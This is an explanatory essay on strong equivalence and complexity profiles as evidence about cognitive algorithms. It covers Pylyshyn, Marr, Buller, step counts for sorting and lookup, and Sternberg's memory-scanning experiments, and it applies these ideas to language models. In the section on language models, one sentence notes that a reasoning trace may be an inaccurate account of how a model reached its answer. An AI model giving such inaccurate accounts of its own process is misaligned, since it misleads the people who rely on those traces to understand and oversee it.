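# Strong equivalence and complexity profiles as evidence that a system computes like a mind

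## Getting the same answers and using the same method

Two systems are strongly equivalent when they give the same answers by the same method. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made strong equivalence the standard for computer models of thinking. A program that reproduces a person's answers may reach them by a different method, in which case it explains little about the person. Psychologists can't observe a mental procedure directly, so they infer it from side effects, chiefly the time and effort a problem takes. A system's complexity profile is how these change as the problem changes. Researchers now compare people's profiles with those of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

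The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, borrows an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A machine receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126. "Repeat the input" fits the first five outputs and fails on the sixth. One rule that fits them all is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

For any n from 1 to 5, one of the brackets equals zero, so the product vanishes and only n remains. For 6 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and the total is 126. The rule predicts 727 for an input of 7 and 2528 for 8, and in the story the machine returns exactly those numbers. Then the programmer comes along and explains that the machine really computes

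(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n)

Since 2n − n equals n, the two formulas give the same output for every input. Procedures that do this are called weakly equivalent.

On Buller's definition, two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also match one to one in any system that can run both. Every state S that the system passes through under one procedure must have exactly one counterpart, f(S), under the other. The order must match too: if one procedure takes the system from S₁ to S₂, the other must take it from f(S₁) to f(S₂). The formulas don't meet this condition. Suppose the machine has the input 6 and has already worked out the product, 120. Under the shorter formula, it adds 6 to get 126 and stops. Under the longer one, it doubles 6 to get 12, subtracts 6, and then adds the result to 120, so it takes several steps to get from 120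 to 126 instead of one.

Flanagan was inclined to count both formulas as explanations of the machine, because he held that explanations need not describe the process that really occurs. Buller replies that the formulas serve here as hypotheses about what happens inside the machine, and they cannot both be true. Ptolemy's astronomy also explained, in a loose sense, the apparent backward motion of the planets, but astronomers do not keep it alongside Copernicus's. The same difficulty arises for any computable function, because indefinitely many algorithms can compute it. Buller also does not choose the simpler candidate by default, since that would assume that the brain uses only efficient procedures.

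A program's outputs can mislead people about how it works. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a therapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and returning a suitable reply. Some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human, although Weizenbaum had never meant the program to understand language. Michael Dawson applies this lesson to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence in the chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (2022). In that test, a judge converses with people and programs and tries to tell them apart. Because the test examines only inputs and outputs, it cannot validate a theory of how people produce their side of the conversation.

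### Levels of description and built-in operations

The usual terms for separating what a system computes from how it does so come from *Vision* (1982), in which the vision scientist David Marr distinguishes three levels of description. His example is a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the register adds, including how it represents the numbers and the procedure it uses to transform them. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the wires and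 transistors, or the gears, that perform the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow exactly the same algorithm as the register, using very different hardware.

Weak equivalence is roughly agreement at the computational level. Strong equivalence requires agreement at the algorithmic level and leaves the hardware free to differ.

The algorithmic level affects which tasks are easy for a system, so it can be partly inferred from performance. Marr points out that decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, while binary does the reverse. Dawson's *Mind Body World* (2013) gives the example of a table of road distances between cities in Alberta. The table shows directly that Edmonton is 439 kilometres from Fort McMurray. Finding the compass direction from one to the other takes far more work, even though a statistical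 procedure could reconstruct a map from the table. On a map, directions are quick to read, but distances take longer because they have to be measured. If a system answered distance questions at once and direction questions only after a delay, that would be some evidence that it stores a table.

Marr applied this sort of evidence to his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, one in 1976 and another in 1979, both based on the same computational theory. They came to believe, mainly because of experiments on human perception, that the brain uses something close to the 1979 algorithm and not the 1976 one.

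An algorithm is a sequence of basic steps, but what counts as a basic step depends on the machine, a complication Pylyshyn thought central. A system's functional architecture, in his terms, is the fixed set of basic operations and resources from which its algorithms are made. In the longer of Flanagan's formulas, doubling n is one step on a machine with multiplication built in. On a machine that can only add and subtract, multiplication is a small program, and the long product at the front of the formula becomes a long run of additions. The same formula produces a different sequence of states on each machine. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn therefore holds that there is no neutral way to describe a mental process, because every algorithm presupposes some architecture.

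The architecture is what a system has before anyone programs it, or before it learns anything in particular. Programs, rules, beliefs and goals can vary while the architecture stays the same. Pylyshyn offers tests for showing that a supposedly basic operation is not basic. If an experimenter finds intermediate states inside the operation, it must have parts. If it changes in a rational way with what the person believes or wants, it belongs to the program. He admits that these tests can show that an operation is composite but cannot prove that it is basic.

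Marr's scheme has no separate level for this layer, and other theorists have proposed splitting his algorithmic level to add one. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, divides an architecture into basic representations, basic operators and a control structure that schedules them. The control structure alone can affect timing. For example, ACT-R, an architecture for simulating human thought, applies one rule at a time, whereas a rival called 4CAPS applies every rule whose conditions hold. The two may therefore take different numbers of cycles even with the same rules.

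Buller's definition can leave out the architecture because he imagines a single system running both procedures, so the basic operations are the same. A person and a computer may have different basic operations. For them to be strongly equivalent, Dawson, following Pylyshyn, requires the same input-output mapping, algorithm and architecture. This demanding sense of strong equivalence is the one that matters for claims about minds.

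### Timing thought

Psychologists were timing mental processes long before there were computers to compare them with. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders gave people a mild shock to the foot and measured how long they took to press a key. In a second task, the shock could come to either foot, and the person had to press the key for the correct side. Donders reasoned that the tasks differed only in the decision about which foot it was, so he took the difference between the two times as the duration of that decision. For example, if the first task took 200 milliseconds and the second took 270, he would conclude that the decision took 70 milliseconds.

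As Dawson explains in a 2022 chapter, the arithmetic depends on two assumptions. Each stage must finish before the next begins, and inserting a new stage must leave the others unchanged. By the 1890s critics doubted both. Someone who knows that a choice is coming may well prepare the key press differently, and the subtraction then reflects that difference as well as the time taken to choose. The method fell out of favour until the 1960s, when psychologists revived it in a form that kept the stages fixed and varied how much work one of them had to do.

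Pylyshyn counted timing as one source of evidence for strong equivalence among several:

- Relative complexity evidence compares which problems are harder for a person with which are costlier for a model.
- Intermediate state evidence compares the steps on the way to an answer, for instance by recording what people say while they think aloud.
- Error evidence compares the mistakes.

Pylyshyn calls two processes complexity equivalent when the resources they use grow in the same form. He regards this as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Buller doubts even the comparison behind it, because something has to connect the measured time of a physical process to the number of abstract steps in a theory of an algorithm.

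### The same questions about language models

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, that developers train to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually with rewards for correct answers, to write intermediate text before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, and researchers measure its length in tokens.

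*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to these systems. At the computational level, it starts from next-token prediction, because developers are known to optimise models for that task. This training suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where commonness should be irrelevant. Researchers found this pattern in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, which people write less often. A person counting one letter at a time has no reason to find 29 harder than 30, so the errors are also evidence at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues recommend other psychological tools for that level too, such as similarity judgments and association tests. At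 the level of implementation, researchers alter activity inside the network and observe how the output changes.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model's hardware is understood and that its software specifies every matrix multiplication between input and output. Scientists know less about both the hardware and the software of a brain. Yet a list of multiplications does not reveal what procedure the model uses to add two numbers or parse a sentence, because the model acquired that procedure in training rather than from a programmer. In Pylyshyn's terms, the multiplications look more like functional architecture than like a program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the same gap between the function a model computes and the process underneath, and proposes a formal criterion for when two accounts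 of the process are equivalent. The criterion is similar to Buller's condition on intermediate states.

Reasoning traces seem to offer evidence of a model's method, since they show something like its intermediate steps. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) describe the growing practice of treating the length of a trace as the counterpart of a human response time. They call this a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which measurement on a model corresponds to which measurement on a person, and warn that a good fit under one such assumption may disappear under another. A trace may also be an inaccurate account of how the model produced its answer.

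Studies of this kind usually report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 there is no straight-line trend. The units don't affect r, so a researcher can correlate seconds with tokens. Researchers can't tell from r alone why two quantities move together.

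*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others half the time, and after 2 to 15 presses players had to name the odd one. A player could lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what the buttons showed. Across 36 combinations of model and setting, the loss from faulty conclusions correlated with overall success at r = −0.99, and the loss from poor choice of buttons at r = −0.70. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. But every model chose its buttons less well than people did, while several of those that reasoned at length drew conclusions at least as good as people's. People and models reached similar scores with different strengths, so an equal score is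 not enough to show even weak equivalence.

### Three separate questions

Whether a system predicts human behaviour, whether it runs the human algorithm and whether it thinks are separate questions. Prediction is the least demanding of the three. Someone who believed that the machine used the shorter of Flanagan's formulas would always predict its output correctly but be wrong about how it works. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that explains behaviour from one that merely stands in for it. The distinction also counts against older theories of the human mind. Psychologists had taken certain patterns in behaviour as signs that people manipulate symbols by rule, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of this evidence has lost its force now that neural networks show similar patterns.

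The sharpest disagreement is about whether the algorithm is the same. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer a critic, Resnik, who imagines aliens that learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written. He asks why their brains should work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than Resnik does, and add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark they could take apart. That seems right, but this reason to study the shark would hold even if the two mechanisms had nothing in common.

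Whether a system thinks is a separate question from whether it gets the same answers as a person or uses the same method. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers separates the problem of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation from the problem of whether computation is enough for thought. Marr's cash register may use the same algorithm for addition as the child, but hardly anyone would say that this makes it a thinker. Conversely, a difference in algorithm counts against thought only if we assume that thinking has to be done the human way. Anyone who would credit Resnik's aliens with thought, whatever turned out to be going on in their heads, already rejects that assumption.

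## Complexity equivalence worked out on table lookup and sorting

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, chapter 5 of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn works out complexity equivalence, the relation between processes whose use of resources grows in the same form. A resource is anything that independently indicates how much processing a task takes, such as steps, time or memory. Computer scientists usually study how resource use grows with the size of the input, often in the worst case. Pylyshyn wants a finer complexity profile that includes differences between inputs of the same size, down to the effect of individual symbols. For example, a sorting procedure may take longer on some lists than on others of the same length.

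Total running time doesn't count in the comparison, because the same program runs faster on a faster machine. How running time changes with the size of the input matters more. If one procedure takes the same time on every input and another takes longer as the input grows, hardly anyone would call them the same algorithm.

### Which steps can be merged

The pattern can also change with the machine, so Pylyshyn distinguishes direct execution from emulation. An architecture executes an algorithm directly if it has a built-in operation for every elementary step. If a programmer has to assemble some of those steps from smaller operations, the machine is emulating a different architecture, and only the emulated one executes the algorithm directly.

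One of his examples is a hash table, which turns a name into a number and uses that number as the address of the entry. This requires a machine that can fetch whatever is at a given address. The machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s can only emulate the fetch, because it keeps its symbols on a tape and moves along it one square at a time. Binary search, the "Twenty Questions" strategy of repeatedly halving the range, instead requires a machine that can find a midpoint between two names, which it can do if the names are numbers and it has built-in arithmetic.

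Some differences between programs don't affect the profile. Suppose one program performs four operations in a row and another gets the same result in a single, more powerful operation. If every operation takes a fixed amount of time, the first program takes four steps on every input and the second takes one. Both profiles are flat, and Pylyshyn treats the programs as complexity equivalent. Any unbranched run of such operations can be merged into one in this way.

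A loop is different if the number of rounds depends on the input. A program that repeats an operation once for each item in a list takes 5 rounds for 5 items and 50 for 50. Replacing the loop with a single operation that always takes the same time would turn a rising profile into a flat one, so Pylyshyn does not allow it. He also does not count a subprocess as basic if it calls itself repeatedly, as some programs for parsing sentences do, because its use of time and memory varies with the input.

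One machine may need four steps to do what another does in one, so he compares resource use only up to a linear transform, which means multiplying every count by one constant and adding another. A program that takes n steps and one that takes 3n + 5 therefore have the same profile. If two programs are measured on only two inputs, and both take more steps on input B than on input A, some linear transform will always match the two pairs of numbers. Two inputs can distinguish the programs only if each program takes more steps on a different input, or if one program takes the same number of steps on both and the other doesn't. With three or more inputs, the relative sizes of the gaps between the counts can also distinguish them.

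However, merging steps can change the counts by more than a linear transform. Suppose a program runs a loop of three steps n times and then a loop of one step n² times. For n = 1, 2 and 3, it takes 4, 10 and 18 steps. After the three steps are merged into one, it takes 2, 6 and 12. The increases between successive counts change from 6 and 8 to 4 and 6, which no linear transform can produce. Both versions still grow roughly as n² when n is large. Pylyshyn says that comparisons concern the form of the function and particularly its polynomial order, meaning the highest power of n in it. Merging reliably preserves only this order, and finer comparisons depend on the resources each step uses.

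### Looking up an entry

Table lookup shows how much orders of complexity can differ. Suppose the wanted entry is last in the table. With direct access, the machine computes the address, fetches the entry and checks it, which takes three steps for a table of any size. A linear scan checks the entries one by one from the beginning, so it has to check every entry in the table.

The emulation takes more work. Suppose a Turing machine has the address written as a row of marks at the start of the tape. For each mark, it moves to the next entry, ticks it off and returns for another mark. If passing one entry counts as one step, the trip to entry j and back takes 2j steps, and reaching the last of n entries takes 2(1 + 2 + … + n) = n(n + 1) steps.

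| Entries in the table | Direct access | Linear scan | Emulation on a Turing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 110 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

When the table becomes ten times as long, the number of steps stays the same for direct access, rises tenfold for the scan and rises about a hundredfold for the emulation. Redefining a step would change the numbers in a column but not this pattern. The direct method and its emulation follow the same procedure, yet their profiles differ as much as any two compared here, which is why Pylyshyn insists on direct execution. An emulation's profile also depends on how its program is written. A better program for the Turing machine could carry a compact counter along the tape and avoid the return trips, so its steps would grow more slowly than the square of the table's length.

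### Sorting eight items

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, comparing it with the largest of them first. If eight items start in the right order, each item after the first needs one comparison, for a total of 7. If they start in reverse order, each new item needs a comparison with every earlier one, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28.

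Merge sort combines small sorted groups into larger ones, always taking the smaller of the two items at the front. Eight items require four merges of single items, two merges of pairs and one merge of fours. On a sorted list, each of these three stages takes 4 comparisons, for a total of 12. A reversed list also takes 12, because in every merge one group runs out before the procedure takes anything from the other. Lists in which the groups interleave take the most comparisons.

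| Starting order | Comparisons in insertion sort | Comparisons in merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 5 3 7 2 6 4 8 | 15 | 17 |
| 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 28 | 12 |

The reversed list is the hardest of the three for insertion sort and one of the two easiest for merge sort, so no linear transform can convert one procedure's comparison counts into the other's. An experimenter could tell the procedures apart just by timing a hidden sorter on these lists, provided that time went up with the number of comparisons. Timing sorted lists of different lengths would be much less informative, since both procedures take longer on longer lists.

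Pylyshyn uses the same two procedures to show that his criterion is finer than the usual measure of time complexity, but he wrongly writes that both are of order n log n. That is true of merge sort, but plain insertion sort is of order n², as Dean (2016) reports in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*. On a reversed list of n items, insertion sort makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 1,024 items that is 523,776, while merge sort never makes more than 9,217. A variant of insertion sort finds each item's place by binary search, which reduces the comparisons to about n log n, although it still has to move the items.

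The usual measure therefore already separates Pylyshyn's pair. Merge sort and heapsort, which keeps the items in a partly ordered tree, are a better example because both are of order n log n. According to a textbook passage that Dean quotes, heapsort needs only a constant amount of memory outside the list, whereas merge sort needs more, so counting memory as a resource separates them. Pylyshyn also says that the number of steps in insertion sort depends on the items' interval values (their exact positions on a scale). In the plain version it depends only on their order, so replacing the 8 in the table with 8 million would change none of the counts.

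### Same profile, different method

The two formulas that Buller discusses, one ending in "+ n" and the other in "+ (2n − n)", show that complexity equivalence does not guarantee strong equivalence. For any n, the shorter formula takes ten operations (five subtractions, four multiplications and one addition) and the longer one takes twelve. If each operation takes a fixed amount of time, both profiles are flat and the formulas are complexity equivalent. But their intermediate states do not match one to one, so they are not strongly equivalent.

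More generally, if a program has no branches or loops and each of its operations uses a fixed amount of resources, Pylyshyn's rule lets us merge the whole program into one step. Any two such programs with the same outputs then count as complexity equivalent. For these programs the criterion adds nothing to weak equivalence, so evidence about the method has to come from other sources, such as errors or intermediate states.

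This is why Pylyshyn does not consider complexity equivalence sufficient for strong equivalence. It is still necessary, because if two systems perform the same steps in the same order, and each step uses a fixed amount of resources, then the same inputs must require more resources in both.

The criterion is sometimes stricter than ordinary usage. Suppose one program scans a list of ten entries from the left and another scans it from the right. The first program finds the leftmost entry in one step, and the second finds it in ten. Many theorists would say both run the same algorithm, linear search, but under Pylyshyn's criterion they run different ones. He accepts this because he cares more about having a relation that experiments can test than about matching intuition.

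### What counts as one step

All these counts treated some operation as a single step. Pylyshyn calls the choice of that unit the level-of-aggregation problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who modelled problem solving from recordings of people thinking aloud, had described the problems with steps that are too large or too small. Steps that are too large may hide the thinking that the theory should explain, as "find the winning move" would in a theory of chess. If the steps are too small, each choice looks arbitrary because the plan that determined it lies at a higher level.

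A theorist also cannot keep dividing steps forever. LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi* explains this problem, which goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A theorist who breaks one step into four has four things to explain instead of one. The division has to end in operations simple enough for a mechanism to perform without further intelligence, and those operations make up the architecture.

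Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how the choice of basic operations affects a complexity profile. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, compare a version that uses division with one that uses repeated subtraction. Given 3 and 300, the division version divides once, finds no remainder and returns 3, while the subtraction version needs 99 subtractions. Given 3 and 3,000, the counts are one division and 999 subtractions. The profiles are very different on a machine that divides in a fixed time. If the machine can only subtract, division itself becomes a loop and the difference may disappear. Blass and colleagues point out that on a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the most natural way to program the two versions produces the same program.

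Dean points out that running time is undefined until someone stipulates what counts as a basic step. Complexity theorists do this by choosing a standard model, such as a Turing machine or a machine with numbered memory locations on which addition takes a fixed amount of time. Psychologists can't just stipulate the basic steps, because they want to know which steps are basic in people.

Pylyshyn argues that psychologists can compare the shapes of complexity profiles without knowing what the steps are, how many there are or how long each one takes. This is his reply to the objection that discovering the architecture from the profiles is circular, because counting the steps seems to require knowing the architecture already. A psychologist might, for instance, propose that people retrieve a stored item by name in one basic operation. If retrieval takes equally long from 10, 100 and 1,000 items,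 the result fits the proposal. If the time rises linearly with the number of items, the supposed operation probably contains a loop and is not basic.

That avoids the circularity only when it rules out an operation as basic. A flat profile can't show that an operation is basic, because a fixed sequence of smaller steps also has a flat profile. A rising profile counts against the operation only if basic operations have fixed complexity, which Pylyshyn makes part of the definition. He also admits that inferring an algorithm from timing depends on a further hypothesis, that time increases with the number of basic steps. A computer may take longer to fetch a record because its disk arm has farther to travel, and that delay is not evidence about the program. He argues that the hypothesis becomes more credible when other methods keep leading to the same conclusions.

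Buller thinks this hypothesis needs support from neuroscience. Suppose one theory assigns more steps to problem A than to problem B, a rival theory does the reverse, and people are slower on A. The rival can still be right if the steps for B happen in faster brain processes. Buller concludes that timing can decide between the theories only if each type of computational step corresponds to one type of brain state. The theorists must also say which type that is, unless the longer process consists of all the steps of the shorter one and some more.

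Buller's exception supports the use of complexity profiles, because a scan of 100 entries includes everything in a scan of the first 10. Comparing these scans is safer than comparing, for example, a scan with a multiplication. But the comparison still requires the same kind of step to take about the same time whenever it occurs.

People can also emulate other machines. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can work as a Turing machine, and the time they take would then reflect the emulated architecture instead of their own. Pylyshyn provisionally assumes that regularities of roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds per operation reflect basic operations. The longer the time, the more he suspects a complex process. He also allows that long practice may turn a slow sequence of steps into a new basic operation, so even a correct account of a person's architecture might not hold a year later.

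### Later work on when two algorithms are the same

In 1984 Pylyshyn could find no well-developed theory of when two algorithms are the same. Some computer scientists have since concluded that no single theory is possible. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) state their conclusion in their title, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Blass and colleagues argue that no equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of sameness. Under any equivalence relation, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. In their view, sameness of algorithms may not meet this condition, and it also depends on one's purpose. Someone programming a phone may treat two programs as different because one needs more memory, while someone with a large computer may ignore the difference.

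One of their examples is how Blass alphabetizes exam papers. He divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion and then merges the stacks. This is merge sort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. A large pile allows many stack sizes in between, and someone might reasonably say that each small change in size leaves the algorithm the same, even though merge sort and insertion sort are different algorithms.

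Comparison counts for eight papers show what happens to the profile along the way:

| Papers in each stack | Comparisons if already sorted | Comparisons if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 |

The complexity profile changes gradually, as does the judgment of sameness. The order of growth divides the cases more sharply. As the number of papers n increases, the worst-case number of comparisons grows as n log n if the stacks stay the same size, and as n² if the number of stacks stays the same and each stack grows.

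Complexity equivalence survives this argument fairly well. Once a theorist has chosen the resource, the unit for measuring it and the inputs, having the same profile up to a linear transform is an equivalence relation. Pylyshyn never needed it to match the ordinary notion of an algorithm. His strong equivalence is more vulnerable to the argument because it requires two systems to run the same algorithm. He can reply that the architecture fixes how finely to describe the steps, but then whether two algorithms are the same depends on the architecture. Blass and colleagues leave room for such a notion, since they expect any useful standard of sameness to serve a particular purpose and rule out only one that would serve every purpose.

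Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives another reason not to define algorithms as groups of equivalent programs. Any program that implements Euclid's subtraction version also implements the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. A program that finds remainders by long division implements only the division version. Implementation therefore holds in only one direction, whereas an equivalence relation must hold in both. Pylyshyn would not count the subtraction loop as one step, so his criterion separates programs that Seiller's relation connects.

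Software researchers use complexity in much the way Pylyshyn proposed. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) assembled 350 Python programs for sorting lists, searching them and testing whether numbers are prime. They treat a difference in complexity as strong evidence that two algorithms differ, and a match as necessary but not sufficient for calling them the same. They measure memory use by running a program on inputs of increasing size and taking the ratios between successive measurements, which removes differences of scale. They also construct worst-case inputs, because a random sample might contain none. Similarly, an experimenter who gave the hidden sorter only random lists could miss the difference between 12 and 28.

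*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance, based on chains of rewriting rules that turn one program into another. Each rule must preserve the behaviour of every program it can be applied to, and its complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that carries it out. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the most complex rule in the best available chain. Doubrovinski proves that for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate this distance to within a constant factor, even with access to the answer to whether any given program will ever stop. Psychologists could not use such a measure on people, but they can collect a complexity profile with a timer and a well-chosen set of problems.

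## How people search a short list in memory

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Saul Sternberg (1966) measured the complexity profile of checking whether a digit was in a list the person had just seen. Eight students at the University of Pennsylvania saw between one and six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the list in order. Sternberg rewarded speed but kept the task easy enough that students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. Forgetting therefore had little effect on the response times, so differences between them could reveal how people retrieve what they remember.

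The average time rose with the length of the list in an almost perfectly straight line. For a list of s digits it was about

397 + 38s milliseconds

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another. On this view, the slope, 38 milliseconds, is the average time for one comparison. The intercept, 397 milliseconds, is the time for everything that doesn't depend on the list's length, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. People would then make about 26 comparisons a second, roughly four times as fast as they can say digits silently to themselves, so the scan is probably not the silent rehearsal that the students reported.

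In a second experiment, six students kept the same list of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds, even though the students had already used the list on an average of about 120 trials.

### Whether the search stops at a match

A serial search, which deals with one item at a time, can be self-terminating or exhaustive. A self-terminating search stops as soon as it finds a match, while an exhaustive search goes through the whole list before answering. If the test digit is absent, both make s comparisons. If it is present, the exhaustive search still makes s comparisons, but the self-terminating one makes one comparison if the match comes first, two if it comes second, and so on. For six digits the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5, and for s digits it is (s + 1)/2. With Sternberg's slope and intercept, the predicted times in milliseconds are:

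| Digits in the list | Exhaustive, present or absent | Self-terminating, absent | Self-terminating, present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 435 | 435 |
| 2 | 473 | 473 | 454 |
| 4 | 549 | 549 | 492 |
| 6 | 625 | 625 | 530 |

With six digits in the list, a self-terminating search finds a present digit 95 milliseconds sooner than it rejects an absent one. Each digit added to the list lengthens this search by 19 milliseconds when the target is present and 38 milliseconds when it is absent. An exhaustive search lengthens by the same amount in both cases.

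Sternberg found that response time rose with list length at nearly the same rate for present and absent digits. For lists of two to six digits, the slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2. Including single-digit lists raised the difference to 9.6 milliseconds, because students recognised a lone digit about 50 milliseconds faster than they rejected one. But this made the slope steeper for present digits, and a self-terminating search predicts the opposite. In the second experiment, the slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive.

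Sternberg suggested how a search that continues after a match could be faster than one that stops. Each comparison takes 38 milliseconds. Suppose that checking for a match takes another 100 milliseconds and interrupts the scan. A search that checks after every comparison then takes 3.5 × 138 = 483 milliseconds on average to find a digit in a list of six. A search that makes all six comparisons and checks once takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds. Buller later cited people's exhaustive search as evidence that the brain is not maximally efficient, since it seems wasteful to continue after a match.

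The same kind of reasoning can favour a self-terminating search. In Sternberg's *Retrieval of contextual information from memory* (1967), people had to name the item that came after the test item in the list. Their response times again rose in a straight line with list length, but also depended on the test item's position. Sternberg inferred a self-terminating search at about four items a second.

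### A parallel search with the same times

Sternberg's other inference, that people make one comparison at a time, is less secure. A parallel search, which starts all the comparisons together, can also take longer on average for longer lists, because it finishes only when the slowest comparison does, and the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But if the comparison times are independent and do not change with the length of the list, each extra digit adds less time than the one before. Sternberg calculated an upper limit on the increase for such a search, and the students' times rose by more.

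His calculation did not cover a parallel search in which each comparison slows down as the number of comparisons grows. Around 1970 several psychologists showed that such a search can produce a straight line. One of them, James Townsend, examined systems with exponential finishing times in *A note on the identifiably of parallel and serial processes*. In these systems, a process's chance of finishing in the next millisecond is the same however long it has been running.

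Suppose the search has a fixed total capacity, and a comparison using all of it takes 38 milliseconds on average. With six digits, each comparison gets a sixth of the capacity and would take 228 milliseconds on average. But because six are running, the first finishes after an average of 228/6 = 38 milliseconds. The search then divides its capacity among the other five. Each would now take another 190 milliseconds on average, whatever progress it had made, and the first of these finishes after an average of 190/5 = 38 milliseconds. The same happens with four, three, two and one, so the six waits add up to an average of 228 milliseconds.

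In general, let v be the rate at which a comparison finishes when it has the full capacity, here 1/38 per millisecond. When k comparisons are unfinished, each has the rate v/k. If several independent exponential processes run at once, the time until the first one finishes is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of their rates. That sum is k × v/k = v, so each wait lasts 1/v on average and the whole search takes an average of s/v, or 38 × s milliseconds. The table leaves out the 397 milliseconds for seeing and responding.

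| Digits in the list | Serial exhaustive search | Parallel, fixed total capacity | Parallel, full speed for every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

If the serial comparisons also have exponential times, the serial and parallel searches match in their full distribution of times as well as their averages, so timing more people on more lists would not help tell them apart. The match depends on moving capacity to unfinished items. If each of the six comparisons kept its original sixth of the capacity to the end, the parallel search would take about 559 milliseconds on average.

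Psychologists call this mimicry, meaning that two different processes predict the same measurements. The serial and parallel searches are complexity equivalent because their times grow in exactly the same way. They are not strongly equivalent, because the parallel search may have several comparisons partly done at any moment, while the serial search has at most one.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, treats a straight-line rise in response time with list length as evidence of limited capacity, which may or may not come from searching serially. A flat line is more informative, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up in proportion to the length of the list. Townsend complained that researchers were still inferring serial search from rising straight lines, sometimes because they thought it was the simpler explanation.

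He doubted that the serial account was simpler once practice was considered. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Architectures* describes experiments by Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin in which adding to the memorised list did not slow people down when some items were always targets and never distractors. To explain this, practice would only have to increase the capacity of a parallel search, but it would have to replace a serial search with a different kind. People also practised in Sternberg's second experiment, and longer lists still slowed them down, but there a digit that was on the list in one part of the session was a distractor in the others.

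In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn groups Townsend with John Anderson, who argued that behaviour alone cannot decide between theories of this kind. But Townsend later looked for experiments that could distinguish them.

### Experiments that vary the difficulty of each item

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They argue that this is partly because researchers have often confused the distinction with other properties of a search: when it stops, whether the comparisons affect one another, and how capacity changes with load. Adding items to a list increases the load, so a search that slows down on longer lists may be parallel but limited in capacity.

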